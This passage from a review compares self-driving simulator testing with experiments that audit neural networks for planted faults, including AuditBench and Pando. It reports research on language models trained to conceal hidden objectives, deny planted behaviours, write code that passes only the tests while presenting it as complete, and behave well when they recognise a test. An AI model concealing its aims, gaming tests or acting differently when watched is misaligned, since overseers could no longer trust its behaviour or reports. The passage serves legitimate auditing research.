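Whenever Chauffeur's results differed by more than 2.5 degrees, its error was larger on the simulated images. Tests in this simulator would therefore produce more false reports for Chauffeur than for the other two. Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had learned the texture of real images too closely. A simulator can thus be realistic enough for one network but not for another, so developers would have to repeat the comparison for their own system.

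The results are encouraging for Autumn and Komanda, but they cover only sunny roads like those in the recording, and the paired images showed similar but not identical scenes. They also measure steering errors, not crashes. A more direct check would be to recreate real failures in the simulator and count how many recur, and to repeat simulated failures on a test track. Neither Haq and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues did this.

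Developers have similar concerns. For *An investigation into the state-of-the-practice autonomous driving testing*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers at 10 companies and collected 100 complete questionnaires. One interviewee thought simulation results were of little use for his company's cars because the simulated car could differ from the real one. Another said the simulator could not reproduce some hardware failures and that engineers also had to consider timing. In a real car, small delays in sensors, computers and data connections can add up until the car reacts too late, but developers rarely consider them in simulation.

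| What developers need | Rated important or very important |
|---|---|
| Ways to identify rare and unexpected driving situations | 68% |
| Automatic generation of test cases | 62% |
| Less manual work in road testing | 62% |
| More realistic simulators | 50% |
| Faster simulation | 48% |

Lou and colleagues found that simulation had not solved the problem of unexpected situations, even though 87 per cent of their survey respondents used it. The most common source of rare test cases was road data, which 80 per cent used. To simulate an accident, engineers typically had to read the accident report and enter every vehicle's position, speed and steering angle by hand. Lou and colleagues sent out 1,978 questionnaires, and 54 per cent of the respondents worked at research institutes, so the percentages may not represent companies well.

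### Varying recorded scenes and generating new ones

One reply to the objection is that developers can start from real recordings. If a test car has recorded a pedestrian crossing safely, engineers can replay the scene with the pedestrian walking faster or setting off later. The scene then includes details nobody thought to design, such as an unusual junction or a lorry parked across the pavement. In Lou and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent gave replaying recorded scenes as a reason for using simulators.

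If the car in a recording drove straight on but the new software turns right, the recording contains no images of the road to the right. Other drivers also can't react to the new software unless the simulator supplies their behaviour. Engineers can reconstruct the surroundings in 3D, but the reconstruction is less reliable farther from the original route.

Learned world models are meant to overcome these limits. These neural networks, trained largely on video, generate what the sensors would record after each action the car takes. NVIDIA says its model, OmniDreams, can generate the view after a right turn that the car in the original recording never made. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) presented a world model that generates both camera images and matching data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture,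 and a tropical city covered in snow.

Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says the broad range of training videos lets it explore situations its fleet has never encountered in nearly 200 million driverless miles. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by Transport Topics said traditional simulators are limited by the road data that companies collect.

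World models therefore weaken the objection, because a simulator can now include things that its makers never built by hand or recorded on the road. But a car may respond differently to a real tornado than to a convincing video of one, and developers have few, if any, lidar recordings of tornadoes to check the generated data against. A world model could also add false details that make a safe car fail, or leave out a detail that would cause a real failure. To calculate a failure rate by importance sampling, testers would also need to know how common a generated scene is on real roads, and the world model doesn't establish that.

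### Which unexpected faults simulation can reach

Simulation is best suited to finding unexpected combinations of known elements. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three vehicles together caused a crash by boxing in the car being tested. One cut in ahead, another moved over from behind and a third accelerated. Nobody had to write that scenario, because the search needed only cars that could change lanes and speed. A simulator that models cyclists and the switch to automatic driving could also reveal the fault Hollander describes, in which the car fails if a cyclist appears within seconds of the switch.

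A search cannot find a fault if the simulator lacks what triggers it. In the example of the cyclist on the bridge, the network misses the cyclist when it sees traffic on the road below. If the designers drew nothing beneath the bridge, a simulator with both bridges and cyclists will never trigger this fault, even after billions of simulated miles. A recording from a real bridge might contain the traffic, and a world model might generate it, but if the scenery is built by hand, somebody has to realise that the road below matters.

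Even when the simulation contains the trigger, the oracle has to detect the failure. A simulator that checks only for collisions would not have flagged Hollander's motionless delivery robot.

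## Experiments with planted faults: does access to internals help?

Nobody has a complete list of a driving system's faults, so a simulator search that finds three kinds of crash can't show how many kinds it missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. They make a model misbehave in a known situation, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it. If some auditors can study the weights and activations while others can only send inputs and read outputs, the difference between their success rates shows how much access to the internals helps.

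A team could plant the bridge fault in a driving network by removing the labels from every cyclist riding above traffic in the training images. Most recent experiments use language models instead. This matters for the results because an auditor can ask a language model what it is doing, while a steering network only outputs a steering angle.

### The auditing game

Recent work largely follows an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to aim for whatever the program grading its answers would score highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One available technique was the sparse autoencoder,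 which breaks activations down into features that people can label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits inspecting these features with helping teams succeed.

Four teams are too few to separate the value of access from the skill of the people who had it. The game is also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can start each run without knowing the answer, but they still tested mainly on the one model. Later studies use the same idea with many more models so they can compare tools statistically.

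### The tools under test

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of patterns from a long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ.

Here a is the full set of activations in the layer, each d is a fixed pattern and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one input. An auditor labels a pattern based on the inputs that make it strong, for example "government regulation".

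A steering vector v is usually the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers. While the model runs, the auditor adds λv to its activations. A positive λ pushes the output towards one set and a negative λ towards the other.

Gradient attribution measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. DeepXplore used such gradients to alter images, but an auditor can also read them directly. If a model decides whether to buy a used car and its output has a large gradient with respect to the colour, the decision probably depends on the colour.

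### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

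The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a third language model, the oracle, decided whether any of them was right. The comparison used 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, about 11,600 in total.

| Tool added to plain chat | Access | Behaviour found |
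|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the tool supplies, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the auditor writing its own prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
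| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They worked because an additional language model wrote a wide variety of prompts and ran them all at once. Without the additional model, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

White-box tools helped only with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, raising average success from 40.2 per cent with plain chat to 46.9 per cent. For models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, average success was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. For models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

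The best black-box result also depends on how the team planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Since these were half of the models, the overall figure of 58.0 per cent implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaws tends to reproduce them when it continues a document, so this tool suits models trained that way. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

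The scoring also favours auditors that make many guesses, because an auditor with nine wrong guesses and one right one succeeds. Every model contains a planted behaviour, so AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

### When good evidence doesn't help the auditor

Some tools that revealed a behaviour in separate tests did not raise the auditor's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

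This is partly because the auditor often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the auditor never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing new.

A tool can also distract the auditor from better evidence. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to bad behaviour it did not have, and the auditor then investigated the false lead. This steering reduced success by 11 points even on the models where white-box tools did best on average.

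An auditor given accurate evidence may still not form the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that gave correct answers only for the test cases and presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder flagged a directly relevant feature, for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, features for regulation and criticism of government helped the auditor find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat. Two of the black-box tools with generated prompts each reached 15 of 16.

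Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools, so their result measures the tool and the auditor together. An engineer who found that a feature in a driving system responded to "movement below the horizon" would face a similar problem, because they would still have to think of testing a cyclist on a bridge.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

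If a model describes its own fault when asked, an auditor who finds the fault with a white-box tool might have found it just as easily by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, where elicitation means getting the model to reveal something through prompts alone. A study that doesn't control for it can overstate how much access to internals helps.

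They also derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the model's answers that the auditor has already seen, V any explanation the model gave, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If W only repeats what the model has explained, I is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy. If I is 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units), the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A real auditor may gain less or get worse, as some did in AuditBench.

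To control for elicitation, Zhong and colleagues planted a known rule in each of 720 small language models. Every input had ten labelled fields, and every answer was a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car or whether to break a safety policy. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. In a simplified example from the paper, the model breaks the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

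A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third received no training in explanation. The auditor saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
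|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps paths through the network | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the model's explanations were missing or false. When the explanations were true, an auditor using gradient methods still did better than one who had only the ten answers, but not better than one who asked the model to explain itself. The other white-box tools made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Each percentage has a 90 per cent margin of error of about 2 points either way, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

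Zhong and colleagues then looked at what affected each tool's scores. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching. For the tools that weren't based on gradients, it explained about 2 per cent or less. Some of those tools mainly detected which field an input mentioned, such as colour, whether or not that field affected the decision. Gradients are more useful here because they measure the effect of an input on the output.

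Gradients identified the relevant fields better than the gain in accuracy suggests. In models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 62 to 78 per cent. This score penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. But the auditor often couldn't work out the exact thresholds, so it still made wrong predictions. With rules that used four fields, every method was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, not far above guessing.

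When the auditor saw only three answers instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points, which suggests that access to internals helps more when tests are scarce. A conventional program that used only the ten answers, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, scored between 76 and 79 per cent, so knowing the form of the fault helped almost as much as the best access to internals.

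A camera network outputs a steering angle with no explanation, so the column for models without explanation training is the closest match to driving. Finding the fault in those models is still easier than finding the fault on the bridge. Pando divides each input into ten named fields, so an auditor can see directly that "logging" has a high score. The gradient of a steering angle assigns a number to every pixel, and somebody has to recognise that the important pixels show traffic under a bridge.

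### Finding planted faults in stroke models by queries alone

One medical experiment tested models that can't be questioned about their own behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, for each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They then made three faulty copies of each of these eight clean models, for a total of 24 planted faults.

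One kind of fault made the model predict too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The last kind made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The models calculate log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. The subgroup faults lowered the log-odds by 1, which reduces a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

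The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which could write programs to query the model under test but could not see its weights. It did not know which models were faulty. It audited each model three times, taking a median of 16 minutes per audit, and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent is based on 24 faults rather than 72 runs. The auditor missed only the smallest reversal, which concerned a disorder of spatial vision, in all three runs.

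A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24. It had an advantage over the language model because it searched for exactly the three kinds of fault they had planted and had a list of established risk factors. But the language model's instructions also named those three kinds, so the experiment does not show whether the model would find a kind of fault it had not been told about.

The auditor also produced many false reports by the rules the researchers had set in advance. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60 per cent) failed. Most of these described something real:

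| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: real on average, but smaller than the threshold | 412 |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Liu and Yang sorted the failures this way only after seeing the results. By that more generous count, 15 per cent of the checkable reports were unfounded. The small steps still add work if an engineer has to decide which of them matter, and two of the four kinds of model are designed to predict in steps.

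Access to the weights made almost no difference in the one comparison that Liu and Yang made. They asked the auditor to write a formula that imitated each of the two clean neural networks. The formulas explained an average of 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs when the auditor had the weights, and 94.7 per cent when it could only query the networks. The auditor had the weights in only six runs, and none of those tested fault finding. The design could not have tested whether access to the weights helps an auditor find the faults, because a separate function added each fault to the model's output and left the weights unchanged.

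Queries are also easier to organise here than in driving. Each patient is described by 25 numbers, and the auditor can change one while keeping the rest fixed. A camera image has millions of values, and most combinations of them don't look like any road.

### A planted fault in an image network

There is less evidence of this kind for image networks. Pei and colleagues ran a small experiment in their DeepXplore study with networks that read handwritten digits. They trained one network on data in which 30 per cent of the nines were relabelled as ones, and a second on the correct data. DeepXplore used gradients from both networks to generate images that the first read as one and the second read as nine. The researchers then searched for the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images.

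This shows that gradients can help to trace a fault back to bad training data, but Pei and colleagues knew which two digits to look for and had a clean network for comparison. A developer who has never labelled cyclists above traffic has no clean network, because all the available training data have the same gap. The experiment also had no black-box auditor, so it doesn't show how much the gradients contributed.

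### Bias that the usual black-box test missed

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used a white-box method that did reveal something the standard input test had missed. They asked language models to judge whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual test for gender bias changes the stated gender in an application and compares the answers. Cyberey and colleagues instead removed the stated gender and steered the activations between "masculine" and "feminine", then fitted a straight line to the results and used its slope as the measure of sensitivity.

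They then tried another black-box test, which gave applicants first names that are almost exclusively male or female in American birth records. All values in the table are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Activations steered | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
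| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

Llama 3.1 looked almost unbiased in the usual test, but steering revealed a much stronger dependence on gender. The names then produced a similar effect, which shows that ordinary applications could trigger it. Steering helped by suggesting that the first test was inadequate, and a better black-box test could confirm the problem. The columns are not exactly comparable, because the steering figure is the change per unit of λ, and moving from fully masculine to fully feminine takes two units.

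Steering revealed nothing extra for Qwen. The size of the effect can also depend heavily on how the auditor builds the steering vector. In a task about criminal convictions, Saul, a language model trained on legal texts, had a racial bias score of about 20 with one vector and 4.6 with another. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. Nobody planted these biases, so neither score can be checked against a known answer.

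### How well planted faults represent natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to detect from a model's internals than natural ones. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) often uses thousands of examples on a single subject, which can affect every output. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models fine-tuned this way with those of the same models before fine-tuning. They used the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences.

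Adding this average difference back into a model made it produce text similar to its training data. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing a cake recipe. A language-model auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only send prompts.

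The trace is partly a by-product of repetitive training data. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into that data removed most of the trace. A fault that arises during ordinary training on varied data may therefore leave no such trace. Their method also needs the model from before the fault arose. Developers of driving systems usually have the previous release, which might help them find a fault introduced by the latest retraining, but not one present since the first version.

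Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small language models three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each habit in several ways and adjusted the training so that all versions showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. (It finds clues to a fault and is not an oracle in the sense of something that judges outputs.)

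With this tool, an auditor identified the habit in 41.1 per cent of attempts on models the researchers had trained directly. They then trained models of a different type to imitate the first models' outputs. These copies showed the habit just as often, but the auditor identified it in only 16.3 per cent of attempts. It also did badly when the researchers had built the habit into the model's original training process, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Success on one set of planted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of success on another, even when the behaviour looks the same from outside.

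Mixing in unrelated data hid the planted behaviour less effectively here than in Minder and colleagues' experiments. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Both teams mostly studied harmless habits in fairly small models, so it is still unclear which training method best imitates a dangerous fault that arises naturally.

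*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on mistakes that nobody had planted. In one example, a language model misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an auditor to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour.

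Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a related tool that describes activations in words did not improve the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because natural mistakes differ from planted habits. A planted habit often shows up as an idea that has no place in the conversation, such as submarines in a question about gardening. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already visible in the input, and the auditor needs to know how it affects the output. Both the cause and the behaviour appeared in the tools' results, but the connection between them almost never did.

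This test is narrower than a full audit. The auditor received a suspected cause and did not have to find the fault. It could read activations but not change them, so the experiment did not test the kind of steering that worked for Cyberey and colleagues. The result still weakens the case for assuming that a tool that works on planted faults will also work on natural ones.

Auditors in these experiments usually know that there is something to find, but a developer with a new release does not. In 21 of 24 runs on Liu and Yang's clean models, the auditor still listed at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 runs. If a developer audited 100 models, 10 of which had a serious fault, audits with that study's rates would find the fault in nine or ten of them, but would also list problems for about 79 of the 90 sound models. A program can check these lists against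 the model and discard many of the entries, but only if someone has already written a check for that kind of problem.

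## Faults found by inspecting the internals of working systems

Researchers can score a tool on faults they have planted, but the faults that worry developers arise on their own. Published cases of finding such faults by inspecting a network's internals can't be used to estimate a success rate, because inspections that find nothing are rarely published. The cases can show what the outputs had already revealed, which internal evidence exposed the fault, and whether a simpler behavioural test would have exposed it too. In the most detailed driving case, a test car stopped for a cyclist every time, although its planning network took no account of cyclists.

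### A planner that works through named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) to show a safety driver what a planning network is responding to. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

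The planner receives a description of the scene from the car's perception system, including other road users, the map and the route, but no camera images. One part of the planner proposes several paths for the car. Another part combines each path with a summary of the scene to produce a set of activations, z. The last layer, R, turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving.

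CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new ones:

original planner: score = R(z)

with CW-Net: c = C(z), then score = R′(c).

C is a classifier that gives a probability for each named concept on a list, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ scores the path using only those probabilities, which also appear on a screen in the car. The researchers trained C on scenes with labelled concepts and trained R′ to pick the same paths as the original planner, leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the labelled data contained 130 million examples. On nuPlan, a public benchmark for simulated driving, adding CW-Net changed the planner's results by less than 1 per cent.

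Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the choice of path depends only on the concept probabilities. An explanation written afterwards by a language model would not have this guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the final step, from concept probabilities to path, and the classifier that produces those probabilities is often wrong. On data it hadn't seen, an average of 23 per cent of its positive labels were correct (precision), and it found an average of 77 per cent of the true cases (recall). The screen can therefore show accurately that the planner is responding to a stopped vehicle when the road is in fact empty.

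The guarantee also applies only while CW-Net is installed in the planner. If a developer removed it before release, the original last layer would choose the paths again, and it might choose them for different reasons even if the driving were similar.

### Three puzzling stops

All the tests in the preprint took place on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver. Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood why the car had stopped.

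| What the car did | The driver's explanation | Concept readout | Result of the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | Once the driver had moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off |
| Stopped next to a traffic cone | The cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
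| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had noticed the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | A backup system had stopped the car |

In the first two situations, anyone watching could tell something was wrong, because the car stopped without good reason. Removing the cone required no access to the network, and that test alone disproved the driver's explanation. The readout provided a better explanation to test. Without it, a tester might have changed the road markings or the map before thinking of the parked vehicles.

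CW-Net showed that the planner responded as if there were a stopped vehicle beyond the cone, but not why. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and co-authored the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the readout helped the team understand and eventually resolve the problem. He also says that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so these faults are weak evidence of how often a current robotaxi would have similar ones.

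### The car that always stopped for a cyclist

For each cyclist test, the driver switched to self-driving mode while approaching the cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car reliably stopped. After noticing that the cyclist concept was staying below 1 per cent, the driver began switching over at lower speeds.

Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. The car's rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and braked.

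In a road log that recorded only the car's behaviour, every one of these tests would have been a success, because the car met the trigger, stopped in time and needed no intervention from the driver. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the planner's dangerous path was an error that never became a failure. More driving would have added more successes to the log and increased unjustified confidence in the planner.

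A fault in a self-driving car's planner can stay hidden when emergency braking prevents most of the collisions it would cause, but the car has still lost a layer of protection. Suppose engineers believe that the planner misses one cyclist in 1,000 and that emergency braking fails in one of every 1,000 cases where the car needs it. If these failures are independent, the engineers would expect one collision in a million encounters. If the planner in fact misses every cyclist, the rate is one collision in 1,000 encounters. Testers who watched only for collisions would still need about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

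### Cheaper ways to find the same fault

Several simpler tests could have exposed the planner's fault. The planned path is an output that the test car already displayed on its dashboard, so a program could have compared each path with the cyclist's position and reported any that led to a collision. Engineers could also have logged each time the backup system overruled the planner, or run the planner in simulation with the backup switched off. These tests require someone to judge the planner separately from the car, as MoDitector does for perception and prediction, but they don't require access to weights or activations.

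Reading the list of inputs that the planner accepts would have been an even simpler check. If the planner has no suitable way to represent a cyclist, training cannot teach it to respond to one properly. But this is easier to say once the fault is known. The readout was useful because it raised the suspicion during an ordinary test, when the car's behaviour gave no reason to look further.

However, the readout did not identify the cause. A low probability could have meant that the planner had ignored the cyclist or that the concept classifier had made one of its frequent mistakes. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists or that the training method was ineffective. Their analysis of the planner's inputs points to a different repair, because adding more scenes with cyclists would help little if the planner can't represent cyclists properly. Developers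 therefore need to investigate the cause before they retrain.

### What the human studies measured

In the preprint's online study, 120 participants saw reconstructions of the three situations with either CW-Net's explanation or a generic one. They rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first explanation. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic explanation, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The result shows that ordinary people could understand the readout and would change their minds because of it, but not that they would have found the fault themselves, since the researchers had already selected situations in which the readout was informative.

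The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives different samples for the *Nature* version. One online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study analysed 99 participants after attention checks and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that CW-Net helped people predict the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. The 99-person study used Motional's recordings from public roads, but a human was driving the car at the time.

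These studies measured how well people understood or predicted the car. They did not compare how many faults testers found with and without the readout in the same number of hours, or count how often it led testers to look for a fault that wasn't there. A safety driver can't watch the road while reading the probabilities, and The Rundown notes that drivers needed time to interpret them. It also notes that any effect on crashes has not been established.

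CW-Net's other main limit is that people must name the concepts in advance. In the example of the cyclist on the bridge, a low reading for "close to cyclist" could alert a driver who can see the rider. It would not reveal that traffic below the bridge was the trigger, because the list of concepts is unlikely to include that. The car must also encounter the trigger before CW-Net's readings can show the fault.

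Developers could automatically raise an alarm whenever the perception system reports a nearby cyclist but the concept probability stays low. At a recall of 77 per cent, a fleet that passed 1,000 cyclists a day would produce about 230 alarms, and engineers would have to work out which ones involved a dangerous planned path. Checking the planned paths directly would probably be less work.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

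The best-known earlier cases come from medical imaging. In both cases below, research networks had learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. The networks are old by current standards, but their failures are still instructive.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A network that identified which hospital an image came from could therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without using information from the lungs.

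The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, new images from the same two hospital systems | 0.931 |
| Network, images from a third hospital system, in Indiana | 0.815 |
| No network: ranking the images from the first two systems only by where they came from | 0.861 |

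A separate network trained to recognise the source of an image was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from the first two systems. To see how, the researchers used activation maps. The later layers of an image network keep a coarse grid of activations, each cell of which corresponds to a region of the picture. The map's value at a cell is

M = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where the a's are the activations in that cell and the w's are the weights that connect them to the output. High values mark regions that raised the score. The maps highlighted the corners of the X-rays, where radiographers place metal tokens that mark left and right and that differ between hospitals.

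The maps showed how a network could recognise the hospital, but a behavioural test had already exposed the problem when performance fell in Indiana. Ranking the images by source was an even simpler check, because it required no network. Zech and colleagues supported the explanation by changing the training data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital system as in the other, the network did better on images from those two systems but not on images from Indiana.

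Internal evidence contributed more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). Developers trained many early COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained this way had an almost perfect AUC on new images from the same collections, but an AUC below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affected the output, often highlighted text markers and image edges instead of the lungs. When the researchers edited the images, for example by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the networks' scores changed.

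The editing was a black-box test that anyone who suspected the markers could have done, but the maps helped the researchers decide what to edit. DeGrave and colleagues also point out that tests at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that exists there too. If very ill patients everywhere have their X-rays taken lying down, a network that recognises the position will keep scoring well. In such cases an attribution map might lead researchers to suspect a shortcut that the accuracy figures would not reveal.

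### How reliable attribution maps are

Later work has made researchers more cautious about these maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method related to the activation maps above, passed this test. Maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing whether or not the network uses those objects.

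A saliency map can pass this test and still be inaccurate. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of diseased areas. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The comparison alone can't show whether a poor match means that the map is wrong or that the network is using the wrong part of the image.

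Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts, then tested whether explanation methods would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The methods were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not.

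This result fits the two X-ray cases. A map that highlights a metal token in the corner is easy to interpret, because the token is compact and a doctor can recognise it as irrelevant. Highlighted traffic below a bridge would look less out of place, because a driving network is supposed to respond to traffic.

### A language model that recognised its tests

Language model developers have begun to use internal evidence in the safety assessments they publish with new models. In Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), this evidence weakened a reassuring result. The model behaved well in tests designed to provoke harmful or deceptive actions, but some of its answers included remarks that it seemed to be taking a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use.

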